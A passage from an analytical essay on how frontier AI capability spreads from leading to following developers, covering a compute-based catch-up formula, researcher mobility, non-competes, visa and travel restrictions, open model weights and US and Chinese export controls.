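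A follower with few chips may also gain less than the leader does from the same methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some improvements pay off more at larger scale. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than the older LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so applying the result to frontier models means extrapolating across many orders of magnitude.

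### The delay formula

With a value for g, one can estimate how long a follower needs. Suppose the leader trains a model today with C operations and the follower has R times less, or C/R. The follower's compute budget grows by a factor h each year. After T years it has (C/R) × h^T operations, and each does as much as g^T operations did at the start. The follower matches today's frontier model when

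(C/R) × (g × h)^T = C, which gives T = ln R / ln(g × h).

The formula assumes that the follower has the newest methods immediately, and it leaves out the months needed to plan and test a model. It also assumes that a certain amount of compute is always enough to reach a capability, with no minimum level of skill required.

One estimate puts American AI compute at 16 times China's, so take R = 16. The table shows the delay in months.

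| g, the yearly gain from methods | Source of the value | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 30 | 15 | 12 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 19 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 14 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 20 | Scher's best guess | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The h = 1 column is for a follower whose compute never grows, which is too pessimistic. Hardware gets cheaper, so even a developer with a fixed dollar budget can buy 1.37 times as much compute each year, according to Epoch figures in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026). At g = 3, that alone cuts the delay from 30 months to about 24. The other extreme, h = 5, is the growth rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the most compute-intensive models. A follower that can't buy enough chips probably falls between the two.

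The delay depends on the logarithm of R, so even a large change in the compute gap has a modest effect. If China had twice as much compute as estimated, R would be 8 and every delay in the table would shrink by a quarter. Growth rates matter more over time. If the leader's budget grew fivefold a year and the follower's only threefold, R would rise by two thirds annually, and at g = 3 the follower would fall nearly three months further behind every year.

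### How a follower could be only six and a half months behind

A lag of six and a half months, in the middle of the range most evaluators report, would require g × h to be about 167. With g = 3, the follower's compute would have to grow 56-fold a year, which nobody believes. With h = 5, g would have to be about 33, which is higher than any best guess in the table but well within Scher's interval. The puzzle is therefore much smaller under the recent estimates of g than under the older one.

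Part of the remaining difference may come from R. A country's total compute is a poor guide to the size of any one training run, because companies divide it among themselves and each also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. If the leading country spreads its chips across several rival labs and millions of users, while the follower concentrates on one big run, the ratio between their runs could be much smaller than 16. At g = 3 and h = 5, a ratio of about 4.3 would explain the lag.

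The gap between runs could also be larger. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 operations. A commenter on Scher's post assumes about 2 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, while Mertens and colleagues use a figure 20 times higher. These figures put the ratio between the two runs anywhere from about 50 to 1,000, so comparing single runs instead of countries may not always make the follower's gap look smaller.

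Hidden compute from rented or smuggled chips would also reduce R, but Chinese labs would need nearly four times their estimated compute to bring the ratio down from 16 to 4.3.

The formula already assumes that the follower has the best methods, so a technique leaked from the leader only makes that assumption true and saves no compute beyond what the formula counts. Leaks save additional compute when the follower learns from them which experiments to skip. That is probably part of why Meta replicated GPT-3 for about an eighth of what OpenAI had spent, although two years of falling costs also helped. Scher notes that a leader's success also proves a goal is reachable, which encourages others to invest in it.

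Distillation could make up the whole difference. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from with 3% of the compute, a saving that would more than cancel a 16-fold disadvantage. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, but the follower doesn't have to supply it. Distillation mainly helps a follower match what the leader has already shown, and it can begin only after the follower has access to the leader's model or its outputs. DistilBERT also copied a small model with a narrow purpose, so the same saving may not be possible with a frontier model.

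A high value of g already includes some of the gains from distillation. Scher's estimates of 16 to 60 include models that learned from other models, so adding distillation on top would count it twice. With g = 3, distillation is a separate factor. I would be wrong to attribute the delay to one cause, since g = 10 with threefold growth in compute already brings it down to ten months, and modest amounts of distillation and hidden compute could account for the rest.

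### When the follower learns from the leader

The delay formula has no term for what the follower learns from the leader in particular. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, adds one. Write F for the leader's capability and F_B for the follower's. In simplified form, Gan's equation is

rate of change of F_B = a + δ × (F − F_B).

Here, a is the follower's own research, which grows with its compute and the quality of its models. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap every month and stops if the follower takes the lead. Gan sets δ at 10.6%, and at that rate diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress.

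Under this equation, a short lag does not necessarily mean that a follower could soon take the lead. If the leader stops, the gap begins to close, but the follower has less and less left to learn from the leader and eventually has to rely on its own slower research. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the leader only slows down, the follower gets closer but never overtakes it as long as the leader's speed is at least a.

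The 81% is based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurement. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from that scenario and solved for the values of a and δ that fit both. In a simpler version with constant speeds, diffusion's share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. The scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, so it may not describe how labs learn from each other now.

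The equation makes the strong assumptions that the same share of the gap closes each month, however far behind the follower is, and that using the leader's knowledge requires no compute. In the constant-speed version, a follower that did no research of its own would settle at a lag of 1/δ, or about nine months, which is hard to believe of a lab without chips. A better equation would make δ depend on the follower's compute and engineers, as the evidence on scale-dependent methods also suggests.

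What a government should try to block depends on which of the two models is closer to the truth. In the constant-speed version of Gan's equation, a follower might be six months behind and get 80% of its progress from diffusion. Halving its own research would eventually add only about three weeks to the lag, while halving diffusion would double the lag to 12 months. In the delay formula, with g = 3 and h = 5, halving the follower's compute would add about three months to a 12-month delay. If that formula is closer to the truth, chip controls would have a noticeable effect, though a much smaller one than the lost compute might suggest.

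## How much know-how moves with people, and can states stop it?

A follower learns some of the leader's know-how from people who used to work for the leader. Companies and governments try to stop these people from moving, or from using what they know, with employment contracts, lawsuits, visa rules and, in China, restrictions on foreign travel. These tools can slow diffusion only if know-how moves with people, and the evidence that it does is better for the twentieth-century semiconductor industry than for frontier AI.

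### What a new employee knows that a paper leaves out

A paper about a model describes the recipe that worked. It seldom covers the experiments the team abandoned, or how an engineer decided what to do when the model's error jumped three weeks into a long training run. The engineer might go back to a saved copy, skip some data or make the model learn in smaller steps, and a wrong choice can waste days of computing on thousands of chips. When Meta trained OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, hardware failures alone forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Meta published the engineers' logbook, but few labs do, so most people learn this kind of judgement on the job or from a colleague who has it. Hiring someone with that experience can therefore save compute as well as time.

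Economists have used patents to study how knowledge moves with people. If a firm cites an engineer's former employer more often after hiring the engineer, some knowledge probably came along. Almeida and Kogut studied semiconductor patents in 1999 and found that engineers who changed firms helped ideas spread locally, especially in Silicon Valley. In 2003 Song, Almeida and Wu followed engineers who left American firms for foreign ones, and called the effect "learning by hiring". It was stronger when the new employer was less committed to its existing technology and when the engineer's expertise differed more from the firm's own. Moves abroad transferred knowledge about as well as moves within a country.

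AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) uses job changes to help explain why some regions do better than others. In the 1970s, Silicon Valley and Route 128, the ring road around Boston, were both leading centres of American electronics. Route 128's large firms, such as Digital Equipment Corporation, made most of what they needed in-house, valued loyalty and guarded their technology. Silicon Valley's engineers often changed jobs, founded companies and discussed their work with friends at rival firms. Both regions struggled in the 1980s, when Japanese firms took over the market for memory chips and smaller computers displaced Boston's minicomputers. Silicon Valley recovered much better, which Saxenian credits to the open network through which its firms learned from each other. The network paradigm originated in this setting, but a comparison of two regions can't rule out that other differences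 between them explain the result.

### Moves between AI companies

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of AI workers' job changes, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They started from about 535 million employment records and mapped moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022, separately for the United States, Europe and South-East Asia. They counted a move as an AI move if the job the person left matched at least one of 213 AI-related terms. They then scored each company with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives a company a high score if it hires from other high-scoring companies.

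AI hiring became more concentrated, with the top tenth of companies receiving 56% of AI hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But the leading group also changed faster than in the rest of the labour market. When American companies were ranked by PageRank using AI workers' moves, 73% of the top tenth were still there a year later, compared with 91% when the ranking used other workers' moves. Only about 3.6% of the American companies below the top tenth entered it each year, though this was higher than the 1.1% for other workers' moves.

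Better-connected companies were also worth more. When a company's PageRank rose by one standard deviation, its value the next year was about 2.3% higher, after adjusting for its assets and workforce size. Companies that rose sharply in the ranking gained about 10% in value relative to similar companies that didn't. The evidence that their profits rose was weaker.

Li and colleagues point out that financial results don't measure knowledge transfer, so they don't establish that the new hires brought valuable knowledge. A company with good prospects may attract engineers and investors at the same time. The study also provides little evidence about frontier AI. It leaves out private companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic throughout the period, and it ends just as ChatGPT appeared. Walmart and General Motors rank among its ten most central American companies, so many of the AI workers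 it covers were probably applying AI to retail or cars rather than training large models.

### Moves between countries

The best data on movement across borders come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, tracked 10,280 of the 25,677 authors with papers accepted in 2025. It recorded where they work now and where they took their first degree, which stands in for where they come from. The table combines its results with counts from Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. The last two rows follow from the others.

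| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors tracked | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| With a first degree from China | 1,460 | 5,903 |
| Share of those who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Number of those who work elsewhere | about 630 | about 1,830 |
| Those working elsewhere, as a share of all authors tracked | 20% | 18% |

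China overtook the United States as a place to work, apparently because it trained far more researchers than before and most of the additional ones stayed. Many commentators read this as a reversal of the brain drain, but the last row shows that Chinese-trained researchers working abroad made up almost as large a share of the world's NeurIPS authors in 2025 as in 2022. For every American-trained author working in China, 30 Chinese-trained ones still worked in the United States, down from 46. Some of the change may also come from the data, since the study depends on authors keeping public profiles up to date and the conference has nearly tripled in size.

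Chinese AI researchers who have already settled in the United States seldom leave. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) revisited a random sample of NeurIPS 2019 papers, in which 100 authors had a first degree from China and were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, but 87% is close to the historical rate of around 90% for Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate.

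Of the ten who went back, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models. Even if few people return, it can matter a great deal if one of them can build a frontier lab.

DeepSeek relies mostly on people who never left China. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025) traced the careers of the researchers behind the company's first five papers. About a quarter had American ties, and 63% of those had spent just one year in the United States. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and their 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could trace, 145 had spent their whole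 careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had worked or studied in the United States. Those 80 were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

The same update reports that 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treats this as an American failure to retain talent. The data can't show that, because a sample drawn from DeepSeek's papers will mostly contain people who went to work for DeepSeek, and will miss everyone who trained in the United States and stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people who were in the United States and could have stayed or left, so their 87% is the better guide to retention. The update is more convincing on its other point, that China can now train frontier researchers at home.

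### Did the moves spread the capability?

None of these studies shows that a person's move caused a capability to spread. They count people but don't measure what each person knew or whether the new employer used that knowledge. NeurIPS authors are also a poor proxy for people who have trained frontier models, because many are students and the leading labs no longer publish their most valuable methods.

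DeepSeek shows that a lab can get close to the frontier when more than half of its researchers have never worked abroad. Those researchers could still have learned from papers, published code, the outputs of American models or the minority of colleagues who had been overseas. Of the 31 most consistent contributors, who appear on all seven DeepSeek papers, ten never left China. The other 21 either had been abroad or have careers that Johnston and Zegart could not fully trace.

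The catch-up lag shows no clear upward trend so far, though it might be expected to grow as more Chinese researchers stay at home and fewer bring back American experience. This is a weak test of whether that experience matters, because people who return today typically left years ago. Any effect of today's smaller outflow would show up around 2030.

A better study would apply the approach of the chip patent studies to AI. It would identify engineers who moved from a frontier lab to a follower and check whether the follower's next models used methods that only the first lab had known. Researchers can't do this from published papers while labs keep those methods secret, although court records occasionally reveal a little about them.

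### Contracts and lawsuits

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving. Michigan created a natural experiment in 1985 when it began to enforce these agreements, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform of its competition law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming compared Michigan's inventors with those in states that still refused to enforce them, and found that enforcement reduced job changes by only about 8%. The effect was greater for inventors with narrow specialities.

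A state that enforces non-competes can also lose inventors to states that don't. In later work on the same reform, Marx, Singh and Fleming found that this happened in Michigan, and that the inventors with the most influential work were the most likely to leave.

California has refused to enforce nearly all non-competes since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered agreements signed in other states. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule, more than the culture Saxenian described, explains why engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs more freely than those in Massachusetts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the strongest contractual tool for keeping staff from joining rivals is unavailable where frontier experience is most concentrated. Britain does enforce reasonable non-competes, and Business Insider reported in 2025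 that Google DeepMind had held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year.

Chinese labs are only six or seven months behind, so by the end of a one-year non-compete, a follower would probably have matched the models that the departing engineer worked on. Enforceable non-competes could therefore protect much of a frontier lab's lead over a rival that has no other way to learn. They would help less against a rival that can distil the lab's models in the meantime, and an American or British court has little power over an engineer who moves to Beijing.

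Trade-secret law applies in California too, but it works best against people who copy files. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving company, sued Uber over about 14,000 files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before he left Waymo. Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted another former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied documents about Google's AI chips and the software that connects them while secretly working with companies in China. Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, accusing him of taking confidential files shortly after he accepted a job at OpenAI, and then sued OpenAI as well.

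In each case the employer could point to copied files, which leave a record on its computers. An engineer who remembers that a certain mix of data didn't work leaves no such record. Courts in some states will block a new job if the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets, but California's courts have rejected that theory. Prosecutions may deter the theft of chip designs or weights, which would help a rival far more than one engineer's memory, but they do little to limit what companies ordinarily learn from the people they hire.

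### Visas and research security

The main American restriction on researchers, introduced in 2020 during Donald Trump's first term, bars graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have ties to Chinese institutions that support the merging of civilian and military technology. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department also ran the China Initiative, which investigated researchers for espionage and undisclosed links to China. Sheehan and Zhuang write that many of the prosecutions from that period collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them.

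It is hard to tell how much these measures changed. The Carnegie Endowment names the visa rule and China's booming AI industry as likely reasons why more researchers stay in the country, but does not separate their effects. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek report on the study, cites Ma as saying that pay at Chinese AI companies is now fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. Pay alone could keep many researchers at home.

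Researchers in the United States and China had also been growing apart for a long time. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) analysed nearly two million AI papers and compared the number of joint papers and citations between countries with the number predicted from each country's total output. US-China joint papers and citations fell further below the predicted level from 2000 to 2021, even though the raw number of joint papers rose. Since the trend began almost two decades before the China Initiative, the restrictions can't be its only cause.

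There is better evidence on what a country loses by restricting visas. Suppose the United States turns away 100 Chinese researchers who would have behaved like those in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. It denies China the American experience of about ten people, but it loses about 87 researchers who would have stayed, many of whom will now work for Chinese labs. The loss is worse because American labs depend so much on such people. According to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), a leaked list suggested that half of the first team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. It also cites an analysis by The Economist, which found that 15% of the people credited on GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university.

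This calculation could mislead because new students may be more likely to return than people who already had American posts in 2019, and because one of the ten could be another Yang Zhilin, whose company has released some of the strongest open-weight models. But a government that prefers exclusion for these reasons would have to believe that it can identify future founders in advance, or that they matter more than all the others combined.

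Ma wants Washington to repeal the 2020 order. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, also argues that openness has been America's main strength and that recent policy has narrowed it. This may already be reducing new arrivals. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reports a Stanford finding that the flow of technology experts to the United States is slowing to a trickle. Carnegie's figures look better, but they include researchers who came years ago.

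### China's restrictions on travel

China has gone further than the United States by restricting its own researchers' freedom to leave. It began informally in early 2025, when officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials feared that the travellers would reveal technical information, or that American authorities would detain them to gain leverage in negotiations.

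*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 26 May 2026) reported that the warnings had become a requirement. According to people familiar with the matter, certain staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. China had long had such rules for nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives at state firms. It was now extending them to private AI companies, which employ much of the country's best talent.

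On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that China had also begun requiring the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval even for short trips (published in Business Standard as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*). Government departments had already notified several people. The sources were anonymous and didn't know whether the rule applied to the families of everyone under the earlier restrictions, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. The reports are credible, but nobody outside the government knows how many people the rules cover or how often officials refuse permission.

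Under a separate, public set of rules, China began enforcing exit bans on 15 September on citizens it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). InfoCom reports that the bans can last for months or years and can apply to people who break export controls.

These restrictions probably do keep some people and secrets in China. An approval requirement that covers a researcher's children makes it much harder to emigrate under cover of a conference trip. But the restrictions also cut researchers off from conferences and conversations where they could learn from leading labs abroad. As long as Chinese labs are behind, blocking a trip may deprive China of more knowledge than it protects.

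The restrictions may also persuade people to leave before the rules reach them. Bloomberg suggests that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. In Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, several founders who had recently moved to Singapore cited the reports about relatives as a reason not to return, and one said of China, "It's suffocating there." Several founders are too few to establish a trend, and they had other motives. One company expected a valuation 10 to 15 times higher from American investors than from Chinese ones.

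### Are a few hundred people a chokepoint?

One argument for controlling people is that few of them have led the training of a frontier model. Only 31 people appear on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers. Each of the leading American labs probably has no more than a few hundred staff with comparable experience, and their names are often easy to find. If a government could keep those people from moving, a new competitor would need years and a great deal of compute to learn what they know.

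This is a real barrier for a lab starting from nothing, as EleutherAI's failed attempt to replicate GPT-3 suggests. But established followers like DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have trained several generations of models, and their senior engineers can teach their junior ones. The main weakness in comparing experts with chips is that experts, unlike chips, can produce more of their own kind. One expert can train a dozen colleagues, and every large training run gives more people experience. DeepSeek's pool of authors grew from 223 to 356 in a year, while its core team stayed the same size.

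Learning by practice requires compute, however. If chip controls limit how many large runs a lab can attempt, they also slow its engineers' gains in experience and make a recruit from a frontier lab more valuable to it. The Hoover Institution argues that export controls may slow China but cannot stop it, given its strong base of talent, and that visa limits could push China to train even more people at home. The claim about export controls is plausible for older capabilities, but at the frontier, talented people may know what to try and have too few chips to test it.

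The evidence suggests that most controls on movement backfire for a country that is ahead, because it gains more from the people who arrive than it loses from those who leave. Narrower measures are easier to justify. Trade-secret prosecutions punish theft without keeping anyone out, and a paid non-compete of six months to a year could last until much of what a departing engineer knows has lost its value. China has less to lose from blocking emigration, since it trains most of its own researchers, but it risks losing the ones it most wants to keep before officials put them on the list.

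## Can published code and model weights be controlled?

Companies and governments can decide what to publish and influence how people use it, but they can't take it back once it is published. A paper reaches every lab at once, while an engineer who joins a rival brings only what one person knows. Visa rules and employment contracts don't control who reads the paper.

### What papers, software and weights save a follower

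A published paper saves experiments for developers trying to catch up, because they learn that a method works and usually how. They still have to write the code and pay for the training. Published software saves them engineering time and sometimes reduces the number of chips they need. For example, vLLM, an open-source program for running trained models, lets the same hardware handle two to four times as much work at similar speed, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026).

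Published weights let a follower skip the whole training run. They don't reveal how the developer made the model, so the follower gets the model's capabilities without learning how to build the next model. But the follower can distil the model into another one, and the developer can't prevent this by cutting off access.

Tim Dettmers's work on low-precision training shows how a method can spread through publication alone. Training software usually stores each number in 16 or 32 bits. Using 8 bits saves memory and can speed up the arithmetic, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. If a list contains one very large number, those 256 values must cover a wide range, and the small numbers lose most of their precision. In 2021 Dettmers, then at the University of Washington, published a method that divides the list into blocks and scales each one separately, so an extreme value reduces precision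 only in its own block.

DeepSeek, which had to use cut-down chips, later did much of its training in 8 bits and also used separate scales for small blocks of numbers. Dettmers had never been in contact with its team. Mint reported in early 2025 that Dettmers found his own paper among DeepSeek's citations. He was pleased, partly because DeepSeek had published how it used the idea, so he could build on its work.

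The method passed from an American university to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, without anyone changing jobs, stealing a file or breaking a rule. DeepSeek's engineers might have found something similar without the paper, since they had a strong reason to save memory.

Even a discouraging published result can help a rival. Anjney Midha, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, told Mint that Google engineers once published a paper concluding that very large language models probably weren't the way forward, and that OpenAI's engineers drew the opposite conclusion from the results and built GPT-3. Midha thinks secrecy would hurt American labs by cutting them off from research elsewhere. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, compares open publication of AI to sharing the details of the Manhattan Project.

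### Did American restrictions push China towards open models?

If the network paradigm is right, restricting chips should push developers towards whatever they can still get, including open models. Jin and colleagues looked for this shift in policy documents, model releases, software copies, scientific papers and patents.

The policy documents show that China favoured openness long before the chip controls. Its "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 encouraged open and collaborative innovation, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 promoted open-source communities. Some documents also link openness to self-reliance, because a company that can run and modify a model itself doesn't depend on a foreign supplier. The number of Chinese open models grew rapidly after 2022. In 2024, Alibaba released more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family.

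Jin and colleagues measured how developers responded to American policy by counting forks on the software platform GitHub. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes under their own account, usually to use or change it. The researchers compared weekly forks of language-model projects around four events with forks in the week before each event. The events were the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

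In the series associated with China, forks rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, or about one additional copy a week for every seven projects. In the American series, the rise was 0.012, or about one for every 83 projects. The difference was largest around events that directly restricted access to advanced chips.

Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and there are several reasons not to infer more. They don't know where each developer lives, so they infer it from the time of day. They count forks made in the first 18 hours of the day (hours 0 to 17) as Chinese and forks made in the last six as American, whoever owns the project. If the hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese series also includes Europe's working day and the morning in New York. Because the Chinese window is three times as long, a uniform worldwide rise would look about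 three times as large in the Chinese series. The reported ratio is about 12, so the longer window probably doesn't explain all of it, but some of the "Chinese" response may have come from Europe or India.

Other events around the same dates could also have affected activity. The week before the October 2022 controls fell almost entirely within China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would have risen afterwards anyway. DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls. Jin and colleagues also compare language-model projects with other software, which helps correct for holidays but not for excitement over a new model. The figures of 0.143 and 0.012 don't include that correction. Moreover, the CHIPS Act was mainly a programme of subsidies for American chipmaking. Better evidence would come from comparing Chinese developers who lost access to chips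 with similar ones who didn't.

The evidence from papers has a similar problem. After the third quarter of 2022, Chinese researchers increased their number of papers on topics such as compressing models and running them on small devices by more than American researchers did. Jin and colleagues read this as a response to scarce compute. But they counted papers rather than measuring each topic's share of all AI papers, and China was publishing more AI research overall, so the count would have risen even if its researchers' interests hadn't changed.

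The study is more convincing on how widely Chinese models have spread. Researchers in China and the United States mention them in papers at broadly similar rates. Company researchers do too, though they modestly favour models from their own country. Developers in both countries copied the main open models at similar rates just after release, although growth levelled off sooner in the United States.

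American patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT or Claude, but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suggest that legal review and worries about political scrutiny discourage companies from naming Chinese models, and that patents therefore understate how much American companies use them. Publication delays may also contribute. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, so one filed a month after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 would not appear until around August 2026.

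### What developers and governments can control, and when

Before release, the developer has the only copy of the weights and can withhold it. It can also test the model, remove dangerous skills and warn people who might be attacked. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. It is unclear how long such precautions last, because someone with the weights may be able to restore a missing skill through further training, though this takes suitable data and some expertise.

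A developer decides what to release and to whom. It can publish a small model and keep its best one, or send the weights only to approved applicants under a licence. Approval is a weak barrier because a single recipient can pass the file on. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

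Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Every download is a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. A platform can delete the copy it hosts, and a court can order a company to stop using the model, but neither affects copies stored in another country. Users can also train a model to answer requests it was built to refuse. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike, which said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

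A published model can also improve after release. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official open models with 1,792 versions that other developers had adapted from them. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones on standard tests, and small models gained the most. Some of those gains may come from tuning models to well-known public tests. Still, a regulator who assesses a model only at release may underestimate what people will be able to do with it a year later.

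The developer still controls the next model. If it stops publishing, users are left with a version that falls further behind the frontier unless they can improve it themselves.

### How much hardware Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, 16 times as many as GPT-3. The Wire China reports that within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for coding the visible parts of websites and apps, a first for a Chinese model. (Moonshot denies that it owes K3's performance to distillation.)

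Anyone may download K3, but few people own a computer that can run it. The table shows the minimum number of chips needed to hold its weights, for 80-gigabyte chips and for newer 288-gigabyte ones such as Nvidia's B300.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | 80 GB chips | 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | 20 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | 5 |

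These are minimums, since the chips also need memory for the text they are processing, and serving many users at once takes many more chips. Storing the weights in fewer bits can also make a model less accurate. Webster writes that the most capable open models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

That cost excludes most individuals, but a company, a government agency or a well-funded criminal group could pay it, or rent the chips instead. The smallest version in the table would fit on one large hard drive and take about three hours to download over a gigabit connection. Chip scarcity limits how many copies of a model can run at once much more than it limits who can run one. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so a lab with too few to train its own could still have plenty to run one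 that somebody else has published.

Hardware also becomes less of a barrier over time. The low-precision methods that Dettmers helped develop make models cheaper to run as well as to train. Someone who can't afford to run K3 can wait for a smaller model with similar abilities, or use K3's answers to train one.

### What US export law can reach

American export law can restrict a model that its developer still controls. Khawam describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

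The main US export rules generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can obtain without restrictions, so Americans don't normally need a licence to send a public model abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept this exemption. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The government could narrow the exemption. Since 2020, for example, export rules have covered certain ready-to-use files for 3D-printing guns even after someone posts them online. A similar rule for weights might stop American companies from publishing a dangerous model or hosting it for foreign users. The rule would probably face a First Amendment challenge, and it couldn't remove copies that people abroad had already downloaded.

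Khawam argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Large models need chips to run, and the United States can restrict chip exports. It can also bar Americans from knowingly helping foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence agencies, even if the help involves only public software. American export law did not govern the publication of a Chinese model like K3. Washington could use other laws to restrict American companies' use of such a model, though this would do some harm to those that already rely on open Chinese models.

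### China's draft export list

The Chinese government can stop its own companies from publishing weights, but for years it encouraged them to share. Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the 2017 national AI plan, before anyone was building large language models. President Xi Jinping repeated it in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released K3. In the same speech he called for AI to remain secure and controllable, so Webster thinks it was a mistake to treat the speech as an unconditional endorsement of open weights.

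Webster infers that the Chinese government didn't consider the risks unacceptable, since it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3. Open models also benefited Chinese companies by bringing them attention, investment and talent. They suited companies with too few chips to serve every customer while training the next model, and they undercut the high prices of American labs. Webster thinks cyber attacks on Chinese interests might lead to a ban, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the authorities already monitor domestic internet use closely.

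*China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported a week before K3's release that some other analysts thought new restrictions might be imminent. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that officials had begun working on a new export list in the first half of 2026 and had consulted leading companies, so the government was preparing controls while Xi was praising openness.

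On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a licence would be necessary for the core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

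- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters (weights);
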